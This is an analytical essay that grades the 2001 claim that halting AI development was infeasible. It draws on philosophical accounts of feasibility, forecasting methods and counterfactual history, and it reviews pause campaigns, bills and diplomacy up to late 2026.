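*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) defines an action as feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". By this definition, an action can be possible but not feasible. In one of the paper's examples, a person with no medical training might complete a brain operation by luck, but the operation isn't feasible for him because he would be so unlikely to succeed. An action can also be feasible but unlikely to happen. In another example, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter play hockey, but going is feasible because he could easily do it if he tried.

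They don't put a number on "reasonable". Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes it means at least a 50 per cent chance of success, but allows that the right figure may be higher or lower. By that threshold, a halt to AI with a 5 per cent chance would be infeasible, even if it was worth attempting.

Stemplowska's main objection concerns large groups. Suppose the aim is for everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose to do so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so this definition makes the aim highly feasible, more so than a football team's plan to score a goal. That seems absurd, because there is no way to get everyone to try.

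Giving up AI is a similar case. Refraining from building an AI took no skill in 2001, and if everyone capable of building one had tried to refrain, they would all have succeeded. This does not rebut Yudkowsky, who doubted that they would all try.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests of feasibility, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). An aim fails the categorical test if it conflicts with a *hard constraint*, which nobody can overcome, such as a law of physics. The comparative test also takes account of *soft constraints*, such as a country's economic system or culture, which make success less likely without ruling it out. One aim is more feasible than another if an agent who tries is more likely to achieve it under these constraints.

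Holly Lawford-Smith developed the second test further on her own in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), which defines the feasibility of an outcome as the probability that it will happen if the best-placed agent takes the best action available. She thinks philosophers should rarely declare an aim infeasible outright, because they might rule out something very good by mistake. An aim with a low probability can be worth pursuing if enough is at stake, as long as the probability is above zero.

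Some hard constraints are temporary. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can take a class and learn. Similarly, humanity may have lacked the capability to give up AI in 2001 but been able to develop that capability.

Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not crowds. A fruit-pickers' union can pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they spoil, but the same number of unconnected people might not manage it, because they have no way of making decisions together. When she judges what is feasible for an agent, she ignores that agent's own reluctance but treats other people's reluctance as a soft constraint. So it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to let them out first.

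The same reasoning gives several answers about a lasting ban on AI. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Who tries | What else has to happen | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every person and government able to build AI | Nothing | Close to 100% |
| The US government | Other governments agree and comply | 10% |
| A small group of campaigners | The group persuades the US government to try (a 2% chance), and then other governments agree and comply | 0.2% |

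Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a ban is feasible or hopeless, because they are thinking of different actors.

Hamlin objects that the two tests rely on the idea of trying and on the distinction between hard and soft constraints, which both need more explanation. The spread of computers illustrates the problem with the distinction. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated it as nearly a hard constraint on any ban, but it became softer when the leading AI projects began to depend on a small number of huge data centres.

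Hamlin distinguishes absolute feasibility from feasibility relative to the knowledge of the time. Space flight in 1900 was feasible in the absolute sense, since the laws of physics allowed it, but not relative to what people knew then. A grader needs the absolute sense to judge whether claim 1 was true, and the relative sense to judge whether it was reasonable to believe it in 2001.

### Unwilling or unable

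Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that people's failure to do something, even if permanent, doesn't show that they can't do it. He says a person can do something if she would tend to succeed "were she to try and not give up". Anyone could happen to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody has the ability to do it, because trying harder doesn't help.

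Southwood's *The Relevance of Human Nature* discusses Estlund's example of Selfish Bill, who says he can't find the motivation to stop dumping his rubbish. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, so Estlund thinks he is able to stop and his excuse fails. Estlund later imagined a line of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. If selfishness doesn't make Bill unable to stop, it doesn't make the next person unable either, even if the line includes every human being.

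The philosopher David Wiens disagrees. As Stemplowska describes his view, someone who tries in good faith and still can't find the motivation to act really is unable to act. Estlund defended his own position in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Their dispute makes little difference to AI, because by 2001 no government had tried in good faith to impose a ban and found that it lacked the will.

Stemplowska proposes a different way to tell unwillingness from inability. A person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get her to act, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. By this test, governments in 2001 were merely unwilling to ban AI, since proof that it would kill everyone would presumably have persuaded them. But a campaigner can't use an incentive that doesn't exist, so the test is more helpful for assigning blame than for choosing a strategy.

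Stemplowska also borrows a distinction from the philosopher G. A. Cohen between what is difficult and what is costly. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a passenger is difficult, but it may not be costly for someone who likes the passenger. Kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it is disgusting. Stemplowska thinks feasibility depends only on difficulty.

Much of what Kurzweil and More wrote against relinquishment is about the harm it would do. Kurzweil warned of "economic suicide" for a country that gave up a whole field, and More warned of a "frightening dystopia" if everyone were forced to comply. If they were right, these harms are strong reasons not to want a ban, and they may help explain why governments would refuse one. But they don't show that governments would fail if they tried.

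### Three readings of one sentence

Yudkowsky objected that Joy, in writing "we", assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". This could mean that people are unable to give up AI development, that they are unwilling to, or that they fail to coordinate.

| Reading | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Governments would fail even if they all tried | Plausible for a ban that must never fail; weak for a long pause |
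| Unwillingness | Governments would not try | Accurate in 2001, but no proof that a ban was infeasible |
| Failure to coordinate | Each government might hold back if it could trust the others to do so | A real obstacle, which institutions can sometimes remove |

His wording favours the first reading, because he says that relinquishment "postulates a capability" that humanity lacks. Claim 2 also supports it. If small groups could build AI, even governments that sincerely wanted a ban might miss one of those groups, and by his definition a single miss would be a failure.

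But his comparisons with world hunger and dictatorship fit the second and third readings better. Hunger persists at least partly because those who could pay to end it don't, and dictatorships persist partly because dictators want to stay in power. Estlund would call these failures of will, and they are poor evidence of what people could do if they tried.

Even the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is an example of unwillingness, because the Soviet leadership never tried to give up biological weapons.

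If Yudkowsky meant only that people were unwilling, his argument against campaigning is close to circular. A campaign is meant to change what people are willing to do, so their present unwillingness isn't enough to show that it would fail. He would also need evidence that their minds were hard to change.

On the third reading, Lawford-Smith partly supports Yudkowsky. She says that ending global poverty, which is almost his own example, is possible but not feasible, because the countries that would have to act are not organised as one agent. Humanity in 2001 was not organised as one agent either, so Yudkowsky was right that Joy's "we" did not exist. But she adds that separate agents can sometimes combine into a group that can make decisions. Governments did something like this when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Joy had also not assumed that the "we" already existed, since he wanted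 people to agree on their aims first.

Brennan and Southwood warn that the meaning of "we" can change in the middle of an argument, as when people say that "we" ought to do something but mean that the management ought to do it. To avoid this, the agent who ought to act must be the same agent for whom the action is feasible. Yudkowsky argued that humanity as a whole could not relinquish AI, and then advised individual readers to support Friendly AI instead of campaigning, but what a reader can usefully do is a separate question from what humanity can do.

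Grace found the same confusion twenty years later. People told her that "we", meaning the United States, couldn't slow AI because China would carry on. She answered that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. Someone may be able to point this out to people in China.

Yudkowsky's advice can be defended even if the obstacle was only unwillingness. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will put it off forever. Many people think he should decline, since accepting the review and not writing it is the worst result.

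A ban on AI might be similar. Suppose governments could enforce a ban fully but would in practice enforce it only partly, stopping the careful projects and missing the careless ones. It might then be wrong to campaign for a ban, even though a complete one was feasible. Estlund himself says that a proposal for an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Yudkowsky could have dropped the word "impossible" and kept much of his case. But the case would then have depended on claim 3, that a partial ban favours the careless, and his argument for that claim had gaps.

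### The untested conditional

The claim that people would fail if they seriously tried to stop AI is untested as long as nobody has tried. AI development did not halt between 2001 and 2023, but that is almost no evidence for or against the claim, because without a serious attempt, development would have continued whether or not an attempt would have succeeded.

The lack of attempts to stop AI is weak evidence that stopping it was infeasible. Hardly any government in 2001 believed that AI was dangerous, and governments that see no danger won't try to stop AI, however easy it is. The lack of attempts would be good evidence if many people had wanted to stop AI and decided against trying, because people seldom attempt what looks hopeless.

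It matters what counts as an attempt. Estlund's definition of ability requires a person to try and not give up, and Stemplowska likewise requires a sustained effort. Joy's essay doesn't qualify, because he didn't say which AI research should end and he left it to others to organise the effort. For a campaign, a serious attempt would include at least:

- a specific demand, stating which work should stop, who must stop it, and for how long
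- paid staff and several years of work
- direct approaches to the people with the power to decide, in more than one country
- a revised plan after the first refusal.

A government would have to do more. It would need to propose a treaty with inspections, accept the same inspections at home, and offer rivals something in return for joining. It would also have to keep negotiating when the talks went badly.

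A grader should write down what counts as a serious attempt to give up AI development before looking at any particular case. Otherwise someone who believes it was feasible can dismiss every failure as half-hearted, and a sceptic can treat every petition that governments ignored as proof that nothing works.

Attempts can have aims other than a treaty. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes persuading funders to stop, agreeing in advance on when laboratories should pause, limiting the supply of computing power, and changing how scientists publish. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues changed how they published around 1940 to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some authors sent papers to journals to establish that they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely.

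A small group could have tried some of these methods in 2001. The attempt would have shown whether researchers and funders were open to persuasion, though even success would not have refuted claim 1, which concerns a permanent and universal ban. Nobody made a serious attempt at a general halt before 2023, and attempts since then are separate evidence.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the sociologist Robert Merton defined the term as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. In his main example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton added that the prophet will then point to what happened as proof that he was right from the start.

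By this definition, a self-fulfilling belief must be false at first. If a bank is already bankrupt, a rumour that it is bankrupt is simply accurate. So anyone who calls the dismissals self-fulfilling is assuming that a halt was feasible, or at least more feasible than the authors said. The absence of a halt can't show whether that assumption is right.

Merton's bank also shows that one rumour can contain several claims that deserve different judgments. The forecast that the bank would fail came true. The claim that it was already insolvent was false when people first made it. The advice to withdraw money was sensible for each depositor once others had started withdrawing theirs, although following it ruined the bank.

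A bank run is a failure to coordinate, because depositors would happily leave their money in the bank if they trusted one another to do the same. It therefore resembles the third reading of Yudkowsky's sentence and the middle case of Grace's two-player game, in which each rival wants to do what the other does. In such cases, a forecast that everyone believes can bring about whichever outcome it predicts.

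The other two readings differ in this respect. If governments were really unable to stop AI, the forecast was correct, and saying so could not have made it true. If they were unwilling because they saw no danger, hearing that a halt was impossible would hardly have mattered to them, but it could have mattered a great deal to the few people who did see the danger and might have tried to persuade others.

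Discouragement could also have changed what was feasible for those few people. On Lawford-Smith's account, an agent's chances of success depend partly on other people's motivation. If the dismissals persuaded nine of a campaigner's ten likely allies not to join her, their belief that she would fail made her more likely to fail.

### Did the dismissals keep people from trying?

There is some evidence that people worried about AI avoided the subject of slowing it down. In 2022 Grace agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on it. In her experience, people's usual first answer was "of course not", and they then stopped thinking about it. When she argued about it in person, people tended to move towards her view. If they changed their views that easily, few of them can have examined the question closely, and someone might have persuaded them years earlier.

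Grace cautioned that she had seen only her own corner of a large community and that things might be different elsewhere, such as in Washington. She also said that people had thought seriously about some forms of slowing down under other names.

Even if there was a taboo, the dismissals may not have caused it. Grace mentions other motives. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others found the research fascinating or disliked the idea of obstructing someone else's project. Many had friends at AI companies and did not want to seem hostile. Some thought of sabotage or terrorism when they heard "slow down AI".

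But the old arguments were still in circulation. Grace quotes Byrnes as saying that regulation to slow research would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. This is close to Yudkowsky's claims 1 and 4, though Byrnes could have arrived at his view independently.

Wei Dai's second accusation is that early plans to build a safe AI crowded out calls to stop. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he says that MIRI and its supporters argued against objections to their plan, so the objections never became part of the community's shared thinking. His best-documented example is a related proposal, to enhance human intelligence before anyone builds a powerful AI. Dai remembers that another writer's efforts to promote it gained support and then faded. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI was part of the reason they faded, but says he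 has no direct evidence.

The replies to Dai offer other explanations. One commenter recalled suggesting that the field needed money and talent for human enhancement and being told that MIRI must already be working on it, though as far as the commenter knew, it wasn't. People can evidently neglect an idea because they assume an institute is already pursuing it. Another commenter thought human enhancement had failed as an idea because it repels people. Commenters also noted that Yudkowsky's rejection of enhancement had been mild.

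The case against a large influence is stronger. Yudkowsky published his 2001 text through an institute that was about a year old, and the few people who read it had no influence over any government. Joy had a much larger audience in *Wired*, and most of his readers probably never saw Yudkowsky's reply, yet they didn't start a prominent campaign for a halt either. Dai himself asks why nobody whose job was to study such strategies had challenged MIRI's plan. As a student, he had expected whole academic disciplines to study the routes to superhuman intelligence. Those disciplines did not exist, which suggests that the subject was neglected far more than Yudkowsky could have caused.

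The public also had little reason to listen before capable systems existed. An appeal in 2005 to ban machines that nobody knew how to build would have competed for attention with problems that people could see. Grace's experience is some evidence against this, since she had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including taxi drivers before the pandemic, and some were already fairly worried. But a driver can agree with a passenger without acting on it, and she noted that people didn't seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem.

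The people who dismissed a halt may even have made one more likely. Grace credits Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early thinkers with persuading many people, including her, to worry about AI. Their dismissals may have discouraged some people from campaigning in 2010, but without their work, fewer people might have been worried enough to consider it.

The dismissals prevented a halt before 2023 only if they deterred people who would otherwise have campaigned, those people could have mounted a serious campaign, and that campaign would have succeeded. If the chances of these steps were 50, 20 and 5 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.5 per cent. The chance of the first two, which is the chance that the dismissals prevented a serious campaign, is 10 per cent. Even a failed campaign could have left behind trained staff and draft treaties. These numbers are guesses, but the dismissals are much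 more likely to have prevented some preparation than to have prevented a halt.

### Grading a forecast that affects its own outcome

A grader should compare the forecast with what would probably have happened if its author had not published it. If a halt to AI development before 2023 had a 2 per cent chance without the dismissals and a 1.5 per cent chance with them, the forecast of no halt was good either way, and its author should lose almost no credit. If the chances were 60 and 10 per cent, the dismissals would have caused most of the forecast's apparent success. The evidence suggests that the real chances were much closer to the first pair.

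The feasibility judgement needs stricter treatment, because any inaction that the dismissals caused can't count in their favour, however few people they influenced.

A grader can also judge the decision to publish a discouraging forecast by the consequences its author could have foreseen. Merton's essay on self-fulfilling prophecies was more than fifty years old in 2001. Yudkowsky thought hard about how campaigners' words might do damage even if their campaign failed, but in the same chapter he didn't consider what would happen if worried readers believed his own forecast. He accepted that public disapproval would tend to slow AI down, but he didn't count slower AI as a benefit, which explains the omission. Readers who did value delay still needed to know that discouraging campaigners could make it less likely.

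He had no duty to sound more hopeful than he was. Someone who believes a bank is insolvent may say so, and exaggerating a campaign's chances to recruit people would be dishonest. It is better to publish both the chance that a halt will happen and the chance that it would happen if a government or a well-funded campaign seriously tried. Readers can then see how much of the forecaster's pessimism is about whether people like them will try. MIRI came close to this when it called a halt very unlikely and announced that it would campaign for one anyway.

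## What one course of history can show about what was possible

If a treaty had stopped AI development for thirty years, everyone who had called a thirty-year halt impossible would have been wrong. The lack of such a treaty doesn't prove them right, because a halt may have been possible even though people didn't achieve it.

### Cournot's principle

Even a successful halt to AI development would not strictly contradict most of the dismissals. On a fair reading, Yudkowsky gave relinquishment a 0 to 5 per cent chance. Unless the figure was exactly zero, he could say that something unlikely had happened.

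*Cournot's principle* prevents this escape. It holds that if someone singles out an event in advance and gives it a very small probability, the event will not happen. If it does happen, we should reject the probability. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the idea to the early eighteenth century and explains how the French mathematician Augustin Cournot developed it in 1843. Cournot's example was a heavy cone standing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but never happens. He thought probability theory describes the real world only because it rules out events like this.

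The forecaster has to name the event in advance because every detailed course of history is improbable. A critic can't search the years since 2001 for a strange coincidence and count it against a forecaster who never mentioned it. Yudkowsky did name a successful relinquishment in advance, so that event would be a fair test of his forecast.

The principle also needs a threshold. Shafer reports that the French naturalist Buffon treated a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as practical certainty, while the mathematician Émile Borel thought people could ignore a chance of one in a million. A 5 per cent chance is far too large to ignore by either standard, and only slightly smaller than the chance of tossing four heads in a row. A successful halt would therefore refute the forecast if "impossible" is read almost literally, but would only count as evidence against it if the word is read as a 5 per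 cent chance.

The English logician John Venn objected that people often wrongly assume that a very unlikely event will never happen. A weaker form of the principle avoids his objection by holding only that improbable events happen rarely over many trials. But it doesn't help in judging the dismissals, because the years since 2001 have happened only once.

Shafer prefers to test probabilities by betting. Suppose someone bets against a forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, without ever risking more than her initial stake. The more she multiplies her money, the more reason there is to doubt the odds. At 5 per cent, a winning bet of 50 cents pays $10. If she had bet 50 cents in 2001 on a successful halt and 50 cents on the well-informed campaign that Yudkowsky called "spectacularly unlikely", the bet on the campaign would already have paid $10, and the bet on a halt would still be open. This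 would be some reason to doubt his odds, but only if she chose her bets before knowing the results, and anyone who picks those two forecasts today already knows which one failed.

### How much the absence of a halt proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Suppose a serious attempt to halt AI has a 2 per cent chance of success on hypothesis A, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, and a 30 per cent chance on hypothesis B. A reader starts by thinking A and B equally likely, and believes that under either one there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will make a serious attempt.

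The chance of a halt is then 0.1 per cent on A (5 per cent of 2 per cent) and 1.5 per cent on B (5 per cent of 30 per cent), so the chance of seeing no halt is 99.9 per cent on A and 98.5 per cent on B. To find the new probability of A, she divides 99.9 by the sum of 99.9 and 98.5. The table shows this result and those for an attempt that certainly took place. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the observation is on one hypothesis as on the other.

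| What the reader observes | Chance on A | Chance on B | Likelihood ratio | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, and she doesn't know whether anyone tried | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.01 in favour of A | 50.4% |
| A serious attempt that failed | 98% | 70% | 1.4 in favour of A | 58% |
| A serious attempt that succeeded | 2% | 30% | 15 in favour of B | 6% |

Seeing no halt changes her estimate by less than half a percentage point, mainly because an attempt was so unlikely. Seeing a failed attempt changes it by 8 points, and seeing a successful one changes it by 44.

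How much a failed attempt raises the probability of A depends heavily on hypothesis B. If an attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success under B, a failure would raise the probability of A only to 50.8 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, a failure would raise it to 91 per cent. One failure is therefore strong evidence that a halt isn't easy, but hardly any evidence about whether it is very difficult or nearly impossible.

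The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to try under both hypotheses. They may try more often when they are more likely to succeed. If the chance of an attempt was 5 per cent under A and 20 per cent under B, learning that nobody had tried would raise A to 54 per cent. For AI before 2023 this correction should be smaller, because hardly anyone with the power to attempt a halt had considered the question.

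The reader's initial confidence in hypothesis A also matters. If she begins 90 per cent sure of it, a failed attempt at a halt raises her confidence to 93 per cent, and a successful one lowers it only to 38 per cent, so she could still reasonably give A a substantial chance after seeing a halt succeed.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure if they are independent. Five independent failures would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 84 per cent. But if one president rejects five proposals for the same reason, the evidence is closer to that from one failure than from five.

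### Why one result cannot rank forecasters

Researchers often grade probability forecasts by the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If no halt happens, a forecaster who gave a halt a 2 per cent chance scores 0.0004, and one who gave it a 30 per cent chance scores 0.09.

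But suppose the true chance was 30 per cent. The forecaster who said 2 per cent would still beat the one who correctly said 30 per cent 70 per cent of the time. The difference would become clear only over many similar events. The first forecaster would score 0.96 each time the event happened and would average 0.29, which is worse than the accurate forecaster's 0.21. The accurate forecaster would have about an 89 per cent chance of being ahead after 20 events and about a 98 per cent chance after 50.

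*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early forecasting tournaments on world politics, in the 1980s and 1990s, produced nearly 30,000 forecasts. A general halt to AI provides only one forecast to judge.

### Experts who were almost right

People also reinterpret a result after they see it. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that in the 1980s, conservative American experts believed the Soviet Union could not change, while liberal experts feared President Reagan's hard line would push it back towards Stalinism. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the Soviet Union to change.

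Tetlock studied this habit in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense* (1998). A close-call counterfactual is a claim that something else nearly happened. He found that experts rejected such claims when they undermined their theories about the past, but accepted them when they helped them defend a failed forecast. The habit was strongest among people who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

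Both sides of the argument about AI can explain away a failed forecast. If governments sign a treaty in 2030, a defender of the forecasts can say that it came too late, leaves something out or would have collapsed without a lucky election. If no treaty comes, a critic can say that one nearly happened in 2026. Either might be true, since some forecasts do fail narrowly. Writing down now what would count as a near miss, and applying the same standard to both sides, would guard against this habit.

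### Getting more evidence from one history

A grader can get more evidence by comparing similar cases. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues say that risk is most commonly measured by how often a bad result occurs in a well-defined set. An American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake, for example, is about one in 9 million. No such set exists for attempts to give up a technology. The biologists' moratorium, the ozone treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention suggest very different odds, so a grader can get almost any answer by choosing among them. The comparisons are useful only if the grader explains which features make a case similar to AI, preferably before counting the successes.

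Another way is to check predictions that can be tested before the final outcome is known. If no sufficient coalition can form, agreements should remain national or voluntary and omit inspections, and at least one capable country should refuse to join. If one can form, weak agreements should become stronger and gain members, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

Some of the relevant facts are still secret. Gill and colleagues want historians to practise *retrodiction*, predicting what unseen records will show. They propose that historians state their predictions and confidence in an article or a registered report before going to the archives. Organisers could also hold tournaments with newly released documents that the contestants haven't seen. Rival historians could agree in advance on what each theory predicts.

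Predicting what government files will show before they open would be a good way to test claim 1. Britain's National Archives keeps many government documents closed for twenty years, so files from 2023 should start to open around 2043. Someone who thinks governments were unable to stop AI might predict that officials studied a halt and found no way to enforce it, while someone who thinks they were unwilling might predict that nobody asked for such a study. Gill and colleagues warn that some records never become public, and officials may not have written their reasons down.

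Archival evidence has overturned confident claims about what might have been. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) reports that American officials and scholars once believed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had acted more firmly beforehand. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an American invasion of Cuba.

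### Disciplined counterfactuals

When documents cannot settle the question, a grader has to imagine a different course of events. Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for doing this well, which Virmajoki (2020) sets out and criticises in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. The table applies them to the claim that governments would have agreed to a halt before 2023 if the people who dismissed the idea had campaigned for it from 2001.

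| Criterion | What it requires | How it applies to this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Change one cause at a time, and define the result | State who campaigns, with how much money, and what counts as a halt |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit each other and the change | Don't assume both that AI was too primitive to worry anyone and that governments were frightened of it |
| Historical consistency | Change as few known facts as possible | Give the writers a different plan, not a different century |
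| Theoretical consistency | Use well-supported theories | Rely on what is known about why states join treaties |
| Statistical consistency | Respect known frequencies | Check how often campaigns against new technologies have led to treaties |
| Projectability | The assumptions should have consequences that can be tested elsewhere | If fear makes governments cooperate, they should do so when fear of AI rises |

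Counterfactual arguments can easily be logically inconsistent. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to a supporting assumption, that Americans would then have invented the car engine earlier, because a theory of invention that implies cars fifty years sooner should also imply railways.

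A critic of the dismissals faces a similar problem if they imagine an AI disaster in 2005 that frightened governments into a treaty. An AI capable of causing such a disaster would have required much faster progress than happened, and by then more countries might have known how to build one.

Virmajoki doubts that the criteria can pick out one correct answer, because different schools of thought support different stories. He suggests mapping the range of histories that each theory allows. A far-fetched change may reveal a cause, but it is harder to evaluate because nothing similar has happened. Lebow thinks many of the criteria that social scientists have proposed are unrealistic or too restrictive.

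The wording of the question also matters. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. Logically, the answers should match, but the experts saw more room for events to go differently when asked about the violent endings. Graders of claim 1 should therefore estimate both when it became inevitable that there would be no halt and when every kind of halt became impossible. If the dates differ, they should be suspicious of their judgement.

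Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried to quantify such judgements. They interviewed 15 experts and divided opinion about China into four schools. They then estimated the probability each school would give to five future events, as things stood and after four imagined changes to the past. The changes made little difference. For the school most worried about China, imagining that Taiwan had built stronger defences lowered the estimated chance of Chinese military aggression within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent.

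Scoblic and colleagues stress that this was a pilot and that they had estimated the experts' beliefs themselves. The method also measures what people believe, not what would have happened. It could still help in judging the dismissals. One could ask people who blame Yudkowsky for the lack of a halt to imagine that he never wrote about relinquishment. If that hardly changes their estimate of the chances of a halt, his text can't matter as much to their case as they say.

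### Attempts at restraint since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. The demand was specific, so its failure is clear. But the letter mainly tested whether competing companies would stop at the request of outsiders, with no inspections to assure each company that the others had stopped. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what governments could enforce.

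In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, which shows that people who disagree about much else can agree on this demand. No country has adopted such a ban. The statement is a weaker test of claim 1 than the letter, because it set no date and made no demand of any particular government or company.

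The US bill of September 2026 came closer to a real attempt. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". American policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

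Congress has not passed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar also told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A treaty could in principle meet this objection, which is about coordination. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, and revising the plan after a setback is one sign that the attempt was serious.

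Claim 1 could have held even if Congress had passed the bill, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for national bans in 2001. An American ban would have tested the claim only if the government had then tried to get China and other capable countries to join.

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 tests what courts can do. Public Citizen and other non-profits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about AI, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to draw conclusions. If it succeeded, it would show that a small group can obtain a halt without first winning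 over a government. But the ruling would not bind a laboratory in China, so it would again not refute the strict version of claim 1.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision its critics cited later that year, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is some evidence that a promise by one competitor is fragile, as the dismissals would lead one to expect. It is much weaker evidence about a joint commitment, because companies that stop together can avoid the risk of losing ground to rivals that a company faces when it stops alone.

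In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A leading company can evidently hold back a valuable product for safety reasons in the middle of a race, which counts against the idea that competitors never restrain themselves. But the episode hardly tests claim 1, because OpenAI held back a release without stopping development, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

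### What governments did in September 2026

ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that the heads of both companies had by then asked for slower development. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that countries needed to set safeguards. Amodei wanted common standards for testing and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Britain's foreign secretary promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain took over the group's leadership in 2027. But President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

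It is unclear how much the companies' appeals show. A company risks little by making an appeal if it expects governments to refuse. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quoted experts who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was also divided over a coordinated slowdown.

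A few days later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and to call the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Trump had told the United Nations that week that whoever won the race for super intelligence would win overall, and that the United States intended to stay ahead.

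The dialogue places no limit on either country's AI. But any agreement with inspections would probably begin with talks like these, so they are slight evidence that a coalition can form. The American government's refusal to consider a pause is evidence that one cannot, though it is mostly evidence that the government is unwilling.

Campaigners have now made an attempt that counts as serious for a campaign, but no government of a leading AI country has made an equivalent one, so the second row of the earlier table doesn't apply yet.

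The campaign's lack of success so far should not change anyone's mind much, because few supporters of a halt expected to win in under four years. Suppose such a campaign had a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a halt by the end of 2026 under a pessimistic hypothesis, and a 5 per cent chance under a more optimistic one. A reader who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would now give the pessimistic one about 51 per cent.

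### A grade for claim 1

Claim 1 was correct when read as a forecast that no sufficient coalition would form by 2026, but it deserves little credit because that was easy to predict.

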